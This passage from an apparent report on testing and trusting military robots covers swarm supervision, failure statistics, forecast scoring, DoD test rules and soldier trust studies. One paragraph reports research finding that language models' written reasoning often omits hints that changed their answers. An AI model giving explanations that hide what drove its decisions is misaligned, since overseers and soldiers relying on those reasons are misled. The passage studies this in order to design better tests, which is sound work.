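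Barnes and colleagues note that such estimates are useful only if the demands on a supervisor's attention are predictable, which they are not in combat. If jamming stops all 100 robots at once and each still needs 30 seconds of attention, the last one waits about 50 minutes. A swarm that sends 100 separate alerts about one jammer could overwhelm its supervisor when the supervisor most needs to think. One solution is to put a software agent between the person and the robots, as in the RoboLeader experiments. The agent could combine the 100 alerts into one message and suggest a response.

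A field exercise by DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme provided a more realistic test. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) combined five components of workload to estimate the overall workload of a person commanding a swarm of air and ground robots at a US Army urban training site. The estimate frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions, often under difficult conditions.

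One person whose job is to command a swarm can supervise 100 robots, but a rifleman may not be able to, because he also has an area to watch and a weapon to use. Frequent overload is a concern even when the mission succeeds, because an overloaded supervisor has no attention left for unexpected events.

### Reports from language models

Language models make it much easier for a robot to explain itself. Most of the earlier displays used icons and phrases that designers had prepared. A language model can put any of the three levels into plain English, shorten a report for a leader who is under fire, and answer follow-up questions. The planner that inferred the need for a route inspection from a mention of last night's storm already wrote out its reasoning with each plan. But because the robot can produce text so easily, it may send too many messages, which makes a rule for unprompted messages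 more important.

A fluent explanation can also be wrong about how the robot reached its decision. *Humans and Autonomy* describes an older agent by Wang and colleagues that chose its actions by explicitly calculating probability and benefit, and drew on that reasoning to explain its decisions in text. People who understood the basis of its decisions used the robot better, even when it wasn't very capable. A language model's explanation isn't guaranteed to reflect what produced the decision.

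*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) measured how often models' written reasoning mentions something that influenced their answers. The experiment added hints to test questions and looked at cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, and these were exam-style questions rather than missions. But if a robot's stated reasons omit what influenced it, soldiers who rely on those reasons will predict its next decision badly.

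Level 1 and much of level 3 are easier to get right, because software can take the route and arrival time directly from the plan and leave only the phrasing to the language model. Engineers can check level 2 by changing the condition the robot gave as its reason and running the decision again. If the robot reports that it chose the ridge because the lower track was muddy, they can give it the same order with a dry track. If it still takes the ridge, the mud was probably not the deciding reason.

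## Testing whether a machine is proficient and predictable enough

Rerunning a decision with a dry track tests only one explanation. Before a squad takes the robot on an operation, testers also have to measure how often it does its jobs properly and how often soldiers wrongly predict what it will do next. They first have to decide what counts as good enough.

### Task, conditions and standard

Armies settle this for soldiers by writing down a task, the conditions in which the soldier must do it, and the standard for a pass. The same format works for the cargo robot, here with invented figures:

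| Part | Resupply example |
|---|---|
| Task | Carry 60 kg of water and batteries from the supply point to 2nd Squad |
| Conditions | Up to 2 km of broken ground, by day or at dusk, dry or after rain, with and without satellite signals. In some runs, 2nd Squad has moved since the order |
| Standard | Arrives no more than 15 minutes late with the load usable, never enters a field of fire, and asks for help no more than once |

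The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists poor requirements among the main difficulties of testing these systems. Requirements are often too broad, incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. A requirement that a robot "supports the squad as the situation requires" would be untestable, because no robot could clearly fail it. Testers can check a micro-objective such as staying out of fields of fire.

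The guidebook's methods include certifying a machine task by task and using human performance as a standard. Task-based certification would let a squad rely on the robot to carry water before anyone has shown that it can find a casualty. A human standard keeps the demands realistic. If soldiers carrying the same load arrive late in one run out of ten, a robot that is late in one out of twelve is an improvement.

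The acceptable failure rate depends on what the squad would do without the robot. In the earlier comparison of two machines, a failure without warning was a loss of 20 units and doing the job by hand was a loss of 2. On those figures, the robot is worth using if it fails in fewer than 2/20, or 10%, of its runs. If doing the job by hand under fire is a loss of 10 and a failure is a loss of 60, the limit is about 17%. But if entering a field of fire would be a loss of 2,000 and doing the job by hand is still a loss of 2, the limit for that failure is 0.1%. A single pass rate would average these failures together, so the test needs a separate limit for each serious kind.

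### Measuring the team as well as the machine

A robot can meet its own standard and still be a poor teammate. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) proposes a framework for testing the whole team. They wrote it at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government. By their account, no human-machine team had yet been formally tested at the time.

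They count people and machines as a team only if they pursue the same goal, affect the same situation and coordinate their actions. A soldier and a robot that separately search two halves of an area are not a team in this sense. The framework divides measures into capability (what the team can do before the test starts), interaction (how its members work together during it) and performance (what results). Testers apply all three to the team, the humans and the machine. A selection of the measures looks like this:

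| | Team | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Shared knowledge of the mission, clear roles | Training, understanding of the machine | Sensors, knowledge of the mission |
| Interaction | Shared awareness of the situation, transfers of workload, interventions | Trust, attention, fatigue | Awareness of the situation, monitoring of threats |
| Performance | Success, timeliness, quality of joint decisions | Errors, reliance on the machine | Errors, timeliness |

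Testers should assess corresponding abilities in humans and machines. If they assess a soldier's attention and judgement, they should also assess how a robot processes information and reaches decisions.

Wojton and colleagues argue that testers cannot find a team's weak points from mission outcomes alone. In their example, a drone looks for survivors in a collapsed building, a ground robot pulls them out, and a medic treats them. Testers could not tell from the number of people rescued whether the drone searched in a sensible order, whether the robot responded properly to the drone's messages, or whether the medic treated the worst injuries first.

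Suppose two squads each complete 18 of 20 resupply runs with a robot. In the first squad, the leader corrects the robot once. In the second, the leader corrects it in nine of the successful runs, each of which would otherwise have failed. If the second leader is wounded, that squad can expect only about 9 successes in 20. Testers can detect this weakness by counting interventions, but they have to judge whether each one was necessary.

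The framework lists dozens of measures but sets no pass marks. If testers compare two equally good robots on 60 of these measures at the usual 5% significance level, they should expect about three apparent differences by chance. Choosing a few measures in advance is better, such as interventions, the time soldiers spend watching the robot, and the number of times it does something nobody wanted. The 2025 guidebook still describes the department's measures of human-machine teaming as neither comprehensive nor mature.

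### What a series of successful trials can show

Suppose that a robot completes *n* trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *f* and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) ≈ −3. For small failure rates, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so:

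*f* ≈ 3 / *n*

| Trials without a failure | 3/*n* | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A robot that fails a quarter of the time can still complete ten demonstration runs without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1% takes 300 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the number needed rises to about 474, because the upper bound on the failure rate is then roughly 4.74/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs.

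A test that allows no failures also rejects many machines that meet the requirement. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. Testers who want to pass most robots of that quality have to allow some failures and run many more trials. At two hours per run, 300 runs take 600 hours, and the 3,000 needed for the field-of-fire limit take 6,000. Testers can simulate most of the runs, but the result then depends on how well the simulator represents mud, foliage and soldiers.

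The formula assumes that trials are independent, but they seldom are. Ten runs on one day share the same weather, the same trail and often the same soldiers, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between runs on the same day is 0.3, each day's ten runs provide only as much information as 2.7 independent runs (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)). Thirty such days are then equivalent to about 81 independent runs instead of 300, and the bound rises from 1% to 3.7%. Testers can't estimate the correlation from a record with no failures, so they have to use other data.

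The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose all 300 successful runs were on dry ground, but a fifth of the robot's jobs will be on wet ground. As far as the trials show, it could fail every wet-ground job, so the overall bound is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or 20.8%. Another 3,000 dry runs would barely lower that figure. Thirty successful runs on wet ground would reduce the wet-ground bound to about 10% and the overall bound to roughly 2.8%.

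Testing every combination of conditions can take thousands of runs. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, day or night, and jamming or no jamming make 48 combinations, so 300 runs in each would total 14,400. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which gives procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mentions combinatorial testing as one useful method. It relies on the fact that many faults occur when just two conditions are combined. In this example, twelve well-chosen runs can include every pair of conditions. They are a good way to discover that the robot gets lost in forest when satellite signals are jammed, but are far too few to measure how often it does.

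Konaev and colleagues give a civilian example of testing that did not cover some real conditions. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Arizona. Investigations found that its software had recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulation, but handled other objects poorly, as well as people who behaved unexpectedly, such as by crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

An enemy weakens the inference further, because they can choose the conditions. Suppose a visual pattern found on one route in 10,000 makes the robot halt. There is a 97% chance that 300 trials on ordinary routes would never include it. An enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on a board beside every track, and the robot will then fail nearly every time. Such tricks are realistic, since Konaev and colleagues mention an algorithm that mistook an image of a turtle for a gun after someone altered its pixels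 in ways people could not see.

More random trials do little to fix this. The guidebook includes adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the machine fail. A unit could give some soldiers the robot for a week and record how quickly they find ways to stop it, misdirect it or make it draw fire towards its squad. The result depends on the soldiers' ingenuity, and a determined enemy may have months to look for weaknesses.

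Developers can also weaken a test without intending to. If they see the test cases and adjust the software until it passes, the score no longer predicts performance on new cases. The manual therefore requires independent test data that shares nothing with the development data and that testers withhold from the developers. The test data must represent realistic operations and include examples unlike those in training.

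### Scoring soldiers' forecasts

None of these trials measures predictability. To measure it, testers need to ask the soldiers what they expect the robot to do and compare their answers with what it does.

The tester pauses the exercise just before the robot makes a decision and asks each soldier privately for a prediction, such as how likely the robot is to fail the run, or to turn left, turn right or halt at the next junction. Soldiers have a few seconds to answer before the exercise resumes. They should see only as much of the robot as they would in combat, since someone who has studied it for a minute will predict better than someone who glances at it.

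The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures how good such answers are. For a yes-or-no event, it is the average squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (1 / *n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Suppose two soldiers forecast whether the robot will fail in each of five runs. One has trained with it, and the other knows only that it fails about 20% of the time.

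| Run | Result | Trained soldier's forecast of failure | Squared error | Other soldier's forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry path | Success | 10% | 0.01 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Deep mud | Failure | 80% | 0.04 | 20% | 0.64 |
| Dry path | Success | 10% | 0.01 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Steep bank | Success | 50% | 0.25 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Shallow mud | Success | 30% | 0.09 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Average | | 36% | 0.08 | 20% | 0.16 |

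The trained soldier overestimates the failure rate, forecasting 36% on average when the actual rate was 20%. The other soldier gets the average exactly right but could not have warned anyone about the mud. The trained soldier still scores twice as well because the high forecast was for the run that failed.

Comparing soldiers' forecasts with this baseline keeps predictability separate from proficiency. If a robot almost never fails, anyone who always forecasts success gets a nearly perfect Brier score, close to zero, without knowing anything about the robot. The skill score corrects for this by dividing the soldiers' Brier score by the score from always forecasting the average rate, then subtracting the result from 1. In this example, it is 1 − 0.08/0.16, or 0.5. A skill score of zero means the soldiers' forecasts are no better than always forecasting the average rate, however reliable the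 robot is.

Soldiers also get the best (lowest) expected Brier score by answering honestly. A soldier who thinks a failure is 30% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by answering 30%, but 0.25 by answering 50% and 0.30 by answering zero.

Five runs are far too few for a real test. If the robot had got through the deep mud, the trained soldier would have scored 0.20 and the other 0.04, reversing the result. Testers would need many forecasts from several squads, including from soldiers who have just joined, and some of the forecasts should cover situations that did not come up in training. Testers should also separately report the forecasts that lives depend on, such as whether the robot will cross a machine gunner's line of fire.

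After a software update, the same test would show how far the soldiers' forecasts have deteriorated and how many runs they need to recover.

### Machines that estimate their own chances

Soldiers would need to forecast less if the robot could report accurately when it was likely to fail. Researchers call this proficiency self-assessment. *Can you do this?* (2020) distinguishes assessments at three times:

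- Before a task, the robot estimates whether it can do it. This helps the team to decide what to assign to it.
- During the task, it reports on progress and on any departure from the plan, whether expected or already under way.
- Afterwards, it reports what happened, possibly why, and how to do better next time.

One way to make the first estimate of a machine's chance of success is to simulate the task many times and count the successes. Another is competency-aware learning, in which the machine uses its own record to learn when it tends to succeed. After every job, it stores the result and the conditions, such as slope, rainfall and weight. A model separate from the one that controls the machine learns to predict success from those conditions. Before a new job, this model estimates the probability of success and checks how closely the new conditions resemble earlier ones.

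This record is subject to the same statistical limits as any other test. If the robot has climbed wet slopes only 12 times, always successfully, its failure rate there could still be as high as 22%. A model that reports a 100% chance of success would be badly overconfident. If today's load is heavier than any in the record, the model has no direct evidence and should report that instead of a number.

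During a task, the robot can check whether the assumptions behind its plan still hold. Engineers list what the plan depends on and give the robot a test for each item. The resupply plan assumes, among other things, that the wheels grip, the map is current and the robot knows its position. If the wheels turn far enough to move the robot 10 metres but it advances only 6, the assumption about grip has failed. The robot might then lower its estimated chance of success from 95% to 60% and warn the squad before it gets stuck. However, it can't detect the failure of an assumption that nobody listed.

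Even an imperfect warning can be valuable. Machine A from the earlier comparison fails in 5% of its jobs without warning, at an average cost of 1.0 per job. Suppose it learns to foresee 60% of those failures, but also wrongly predicts failure in 5% of the jobs it would have completed. The soldiers do every job it warns about by hand. The average cost is then:

0.05 × 0.6 × 2 + 0.05 × 0.4 × 20 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 2 ≈ 0.56

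The warnings nearly halve the cost, although the machine is no better at the task. They remain worthwhile until the machine wrongly predicts failure in about 28% of the jobs it would have completed, assuming that soldiers still pay attention to the warnings at that rate of false alarms.

In an experiment described in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot told users before each task how confident it was of meeting their expectations. Tasks failed less often when it did so. Participants took more control when the robot reported low confidence and gave it more autonomy when it reported high confidence. Their ratings of trust rose only slightly, but the change in behaviour is the more useful result because it shows that people relied on the robot selectively.

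These tasks were short and simple, and the robot's proficiency did not change during them. According to the study, an estimate made before longer or more complex work can quickly become out of date and lead people to push the robot beyond its limits. A soldier who heard "95%" at the supply point might still believe it an hour into a rainstorm. Estimates made during the task are therefore especially important for a squad.

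Language models could let a robot assess requests that its engineers never anticipated, but they have far more information about robots in general than about the one they are controlling. *iAm.md* (2026) tested an AI agent that builds a software tool for judging whether a robot can carry out a request. The agent had a map of the objects around the robot and, in one condition, a document describing the robot's configuration.

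| | With the document | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | Yes, in 50.4 minutes | No, the 110-minute limit ran out |
| Calls to the language model | 103 | 186 |
| Failed steps | 22 | 48 |
| Successful grasps | 4 out of 10 | 0 out of 19 |

If the grasp attempts were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. But the agent learns from earlier attempts, so the attempts are not independent, and the table gives only one result for each condition. Even with the document, the robot failed to grasp the object in more than half of its attempts.

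The tool kept the checks the agent had added after failures and reused them when the request changed. The agent completed the second request too, but took 94.5 minutes, which might be acceptable when preparing a mission but not during a firefight. Relying on a written description also creates a new source of error. If a soldier replaces the robot's gripper and nobody updates the document, the robot may confidently assess itself as if it still had the old gripper.

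A robot can also misjudge whether it has finished, as the language-model planner did when it stopped after finding one damaged communications tower. It can also reach its goal unsafely, as the tests on household dangers showed. A robot that estimates only its chance of delivering the water may report a 99% chance of success even if it plans to drive there with its lights on, so it should estimate its chance of meeting each important part of the standard.

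Testers can score these estimates the same way they score the soldiers' forecasts. If a robot always reports a 95% chance of success and succeeds 95% of the time, its estimates are well calibrated but do not help anyone choose between jobs. If experienced soldiers forecast the robot's failures better than it does, the squad would do better to rely on their forecasts, at least until those soldiers are replaced.

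### What US rules require

The best-known US rules, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not unarmed platforms such as the cargo robot. Besides setting rules on human judgement over the use of force, the directive requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic testing in development and in operational conditions. Testers must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.

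The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated against an enemy who adapts and uses realistic countermeasures. This standard includes some predictability as well as proficiency. The directive's definition of failure covers jamming, decoys and human error, so testers can't dismiss a failed run because the enemy caused it. The directive sets no acceptable failure rate, but it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds and ties the standard to the potential consequences of an unintended attack.

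One provision requires a weapon to stop or ask an operator for further input if it can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. The weapon can do this only if it detects that it is about to exceed those limits, so testers need to examine that ability as well as its aim.

After initial operational testing, the department must collect data on the weapon and test further changes to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. The directive calls for automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible. Testers must also identify any new operating state, such as searching or waiting for permission. The head of operational testing can order tests of each new or revised state. Changes to how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

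Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon again, both before formal development and before fielding, if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures now differ substantially from what the officials approved. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

These rules cover safety better than they cover what a squad expects of the machine. An update that makes an armed robot pass on the other side of its team leader might leave every safety feature intact and still surprise the squad. The directive does require the services to review training periodically so that operators understand what the system can and cannot do. A forecast test would directly check whether operators have that understanding.

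Retesting also takes time. At five runs a day, repeating 300 trials would take 60 days, so if developers update the software every month, each version will be replaced before its tests are finished. Comparing the old and new versions on recorded situations, as suggested earlier for briefing the squad, would also show testers where live trials are most needed.

The cargo robot could instead fall under the 2024 manual, which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems whether or not they are weapons. Like Britain's directive on dependable AI, the manual requires assessment to continue after the system enters service. Testing must also keep pace with the AI's development. It measures how often the system performs its tasks correctly, how often it performs unintended ones, and how quickly it responds. However, the manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types until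 test procedures for them mature. A cargo robot with a language model as its planner would therefore need operational testing under the general rules in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), with no specific procedures from the manual for testing the planner, its most unpredictable part. The 2025 guidebook covers autonomous systems more broadly, but it is guidance, not a directive.

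On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that. A newer text may therefore replace the 2023 requirements. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, while robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended conditions. By these definitions, three hundred runs on a dry trail are evidence only of reliability.

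A faster schedule might leave less time for tests. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if a revised directive shortened testing. Oakley (2026) reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* that the department regards modernising its tests as crucial to getting equipment to units sooner.

A Senate committee approved a bill that would put the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons function as anticipated. The Pentagon's budget request, meanwhile, proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

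The same bill would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could provide evidence that no test range can. Fifty robots making six runs each would complete 300 runs a day, on real terrain and sometimes against a real enemy. The data would be useful only if the robots ran the same software and units reported failures honestly. If a squad pulled its robot out of the mud and didn't report it, the run would be counted as a success.

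## What soldiers' trust has depended on in trials and surveys

Even a complete record of a robot's failures would help a squad only if the soldiers adjusted their trust to match it. In experiments, people generally trust a machine less after seeing it make a mistake. But some soldiers have distrusted machines despite scoring well while using them, and some civilians have kept using robots after coming to trust them less.

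### Stated trust and reliance

Stated trust is what soldiers report when researchers ask, usually by rating how far they agree with statements about the machine. Reliance is how they act while it operates, including whether they let it drive itself, whether they follow its advice, and how often they check on it. The two can differ, as when a soldier rates a robot 6 out of 7 but still watches it constantly.

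Reliance matters more to a squad than stated trust, because it determines how much attention the robot saves. Some of the best-known military studies measured only stated trust, which is easier to measure.

A live-fire trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020 produced evidence of both. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, report on a platoon that tried out armed robotic vehicles, which soldiers controlled from inside a modified armoured vehicle. Eight soldiers worked as operators and gunners for the robotic vehicles, in four crews. Each crew fought seven engagements, and needed at least 70 points out of 100 to qualify in each:

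| Crew | Engagements with a qualifying score | Total (maximum 700) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 7 | 689 |
| 6 | 7 of 7 | 685 |
| 4 | 6 of 7 | 600 |
| 7 | 3 of 7 | 299 |

(The published total for crew 3 is 684, but its seven scores add up to 689.) Crew 7 was the least experienced and slow to find and hit its targets.

The crews therefore qualified in 23 of 28 engagements, but they didn't trust the vehicles. On a scale from 1 to 7, operators gave their robotic vehicle an average of 1.6 for trustworthiness and 1.9 for safety. Gunners gave it 3.5 and 3.7, still below the neutral score of 4. Soldiers also relied little on the new technology. They did many tasks by hand and were slow to start using it, even after substantial training.

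This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the scores measured the crews and not the autonomy. A crew can shoot very well while steering by hand, and its score then doesn't show how well the vehicle drives itself. The soldiers also had reasons for caution. In the reviews after each exercise they mentioned safety and reliability, and the systems did not always show why they had failed. Engineers had also limited the vehicles' speed in autonomous mode for safety, which gave the crews another reason to drive manually. With so few soldiers and such early prototypes, the trial can't show how soldiers would treat a mature machine. Brewer and colleagues give the ratings by role and not by crew, so it is unclear whether the better crews trusted their vehicles more.

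The gunners rated the vehicle's autonomous capability at only 2.0, although they had never used its self-driving mode. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the gunners may have picked up the operators' opinion. Roff and Danks hoped that a squad could trust a machine by trusting its handler, and distrust can presumably spread the same way. If the one rifleman who works closely with the cargo robot complains about it, the other eight may stop using it without having seen it fail.

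### Marines who trained their own robot

Letting soldiers shape a machine's behaviour might help them trust it if they distrust it partly because it is unfamiliar. The thesis *This Is My Robot* (Yurkovich, 2020) argues that soldiers often don't use useful military systems because they doubt them, and that infantry battalions will be unable to train daily with expensive machines. A computer game could be a cheap substitute.

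*This is my robot* (Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which involved 40 infantry Marines at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina. Nineteen Marines played a game in which they supposedly trained the robot by repeating basic tasks. The other 21 played a similar game to learn what an "off-the-shelf" robot could do. Each Marine then chose between remote control and autonomous mode for a real robot, which had to scout a courtyard and clear a room. Meanwhile, the Marine counted blocks on a screen, to simulate a squad leader's other duties, and could check the robot's camera view on a second screen.

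In fact, a hidden researcher drove the robot for both groups, but imitated each Marine's habits from the game only for the first group. Marines who asked for remote control were told that it wasn't working, so everyone ended up with the "autonomous" robot.

| | Trained their own robot | Off-the-shelf robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose autonomous mode | 12 of 19 (63%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Average trust rating afterwards (maximum 7) | 4.79 | 4.96 |
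| Average number of glances at the robot's screen | 37.2 | 36.6 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The first group did spend about 28% longer in the game, which Yurkovich and colleagues interpreted as a possible sign that Marines would prefer a robot they had trained themselves. But that group also had more to do in the game, so the extra time may only mean that training a robot takes longer than learning about one.

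The trial could have missed an effect of training one's own robot on trust. With about 20 people in each group, it would usually detect only a large difference, of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more, and bad weather cut it short. The Marines also didn't see what their robot had "learned" until it was in the courtyard, because the researchers lacked the resources to add a playback. If training improves trust by making a robot more predictable, the trial left out the step that would have shown Marines what to expect. Nothing bad could happen to the Marines, so they were hardly vulnerable to the robot.

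Across both groups, the Marines' trust ratings were a poor guide to what they would do. The ratings averaged about 4.9 out of 7, on the positive side of the scale, yet nearly half of the Marines had asked to steer the robot by remote control. On average, the Marines looked at its screen 37 times during the task. Those who had chosen autonomous mode rated their trust at 5.04, compared with 4.69 for those who had wanted remote control, and this difference was not significant either.

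### What an error does to trust

*Meaningful Human Command* cites a 2011 meta-analysis in which a robot's performance and attributes influenced trust more than its users or surroundings did. An experiment with the simulated Autonomous Squad Member examined what happens when performance declines, whereas in most earlier work the machine had never made a mistake.

Participants watched a team of soldiers and the robot move through a virtual training course, and evaluated the robot. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misinterpreted the situation and did the wrong thing. It always gave the reasons for its actions and the outcome it predicted. In some trials it also showed the logic behind its decisions.

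The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) reports that people who had seen a robot make an error trusted it less than people who had never seen it fail. They also found it less likeable, intelligent and safe. They rated it less reliable even if it made no more mistakes, though in that case the ratings slowly recovered. Showing more of the robot's reasoning did not prevent these effects, and it raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

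For the rest of the experiment, participants who had seen the robot make an error were less confident in their own judgement of its reliability than those who had not. The error seems to have made them see the robot as less predictable as well as less proficient. For a squad, the loss of predictability may matter more, because soldiers who aren't sure what the robot will do have to keep watching it.

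The participants were observers with nothing at stake, and the Army's account gives neither their number nor the size of the effects. It also does not establish whether they overreacted. A soldier who has seen a robot succeed in 19 of 20 runs might put its reliability at 95%. One more failure would lower that estimate to about 90% (19 of 21), and the robot would then need 19 successes in a row to bring it back to 95% (38 of 40). Calibrated trust should therefore recover slowly when the record is short. After 190 successes in 200 runs, another failure would lower the estimate only to 94.5%, and a sharp loss of trust would be a mistake. People who have watched a robot for an hour have a short record to go on, so much of their loss of trust may have been reasonable.

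### When robots stop answering

Soldiers who join a squad during an operation have no record to go on, so they have to rely on swift trust, the provisional trust that people extend to a temporary team before they know its members. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024) tested how well swift trust survives a breakdown. It used the same three components of trust as Hunt and colleagues (capability, predictability and integrity), which come from a model by Lewis and Marsh.

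Twenty of the 22 participants were members of the public whom the researchers recruited in a converted department store in Bristol. The other two were a police officer and a firefighter, and none of the 22 were soldiers. Each searched a room for imaginary gas leaks with two small wheeled robots. To inspect some of the pipes, the participant had to call a robot over and wait while it scanned a code. Hidden operators drove the robots. For half of the participants, the robots stopped responding to calls between the third and the sixth minute. The tablet showed a warning of a possible communications problem, and then "Robot is unavailable" whenever the participant called.

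After the search, trust was significantly lower among participants who had experienced the outage than among those who had not. Their ratings of the robots' integrity, and of how far the robots acted as part of the team, also fell by more. The logs of what they did look different:

| Average per participant | No outage | Three-minute outage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the two robots | 12.4 | 35.4 |
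| Joint inspections completed | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Individual scans | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Time taken | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |

When the robots stopped answering, participants sent nearly three times as many messages but completed about as many joint inspections, and the small difference in inspections was not significant. Once the robots responded again, participants went back and finished the work. They trusted the robots less but relied on them almost as much, because the job required a robot. A commander who looked only at completed tasks would have missed the loss of trust, which might have shown up later, when the team could choose whether to use a robot.

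The interviews help to explain why repeated silence did more harm than a single failure. One participant first assumed a signal fault, but after three or four unanswered calls "started to wonder whether there was an integrity issue". Another called the robots selfish for continuing with their own route. When a machine fails without explanation, people may attribute a motive to it, which they find harder to forgive than a radio fault.

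Some participants also thought one robot was much slower than the other, although the two had identical hardware and moved at about the same speed. Most participants worked more with the blue robot, apparently because it happened to set off in the same direction as they did. In a squad with two cargo robots, soldiers could come to think worse of one only because it started on the far side of the track.

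### What has repaired trust

In both experiments, some trust returned when there were no further errors. In the Army's simulation, it returned gradually and not completely. In Bristol, some participants told interviewers they could trust the robots again after the connection returned, though not as much as before. One described this as "half trust", because it was now clear that the robots could cut out for a long time. Others did not regain trust, and one preferred to say that they relied on the robots without trusting them.

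Most of the Bristol participants thought that proper communication or an explanation could repair trust. The experiment did not test this, because every participant in the outage group received the same brief messages. Milivojevic and colleagues measured trust only before and after the search, not when the robots stopped communicating, so the only evidence of recovery is what participants remembered a few minutes later.

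The Army's result is a reason to doubt that explanations help in general, but the robot there was explaining why it had acted, and it had sometimes acted on a misunderstanding. A more useful explanation would tell soldiers when the fault is likely to return. Suppose the cargo robot loses contact behind a ridge. If it reports only that communications are restored, the soldiers have to expect another outage anywhere. If it reports that the ridge blocked the signal, they can trust the robot less behind ridges and as much as before elsewhere. This is the specificity Lee and See describe, and it takes less of the soldiers' attention.

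Repairing trust is also not always the right aim. A robot that apologised persuasively after every failure might win back trust it didn't deserve. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes aiming instead for satisficing trust, which only has to be high enough for the next task, as in Hunt and colleagues' scheme.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

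Overtrust is harder to study than lost trust, because it shows only when the machine is wrong and somebody follows it anyway. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, created this situation with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were 25 or under and had some university education.

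Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. For the main comparison, Kahn and colleagues used AI recommendations in the easier rounds, where participants could have checked the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
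|---|---|---|
| Stated trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets and the public reported almost the same trust in the AI, but the cadets were less likely to follow its advice when it was wrong. The estimated chance of doing so was 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, knowledge of AI and accuracy in practice rounds.

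Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets were less prone to overtrust, but they were no better at accepting correct advice. A rifleman with the same tendency might rightly ignore a robot's false alarms but also walk past a mine it had found. Kahn and colleagues also cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

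Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they had read that the adviser was thoroughly tested, and 4.6% of the time when they had read that it was still in testing. The public made no such distinction. Kahn and colleagues count the cadets' response as evidence of better calibration. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but the advice in this experiment was right or wrong at random, whatever the description said, and the cadets could not have known whether the claim about testing was true. A manufacturer that exaggerates its testing might therefore mislead careful soldiers more than careless ones.

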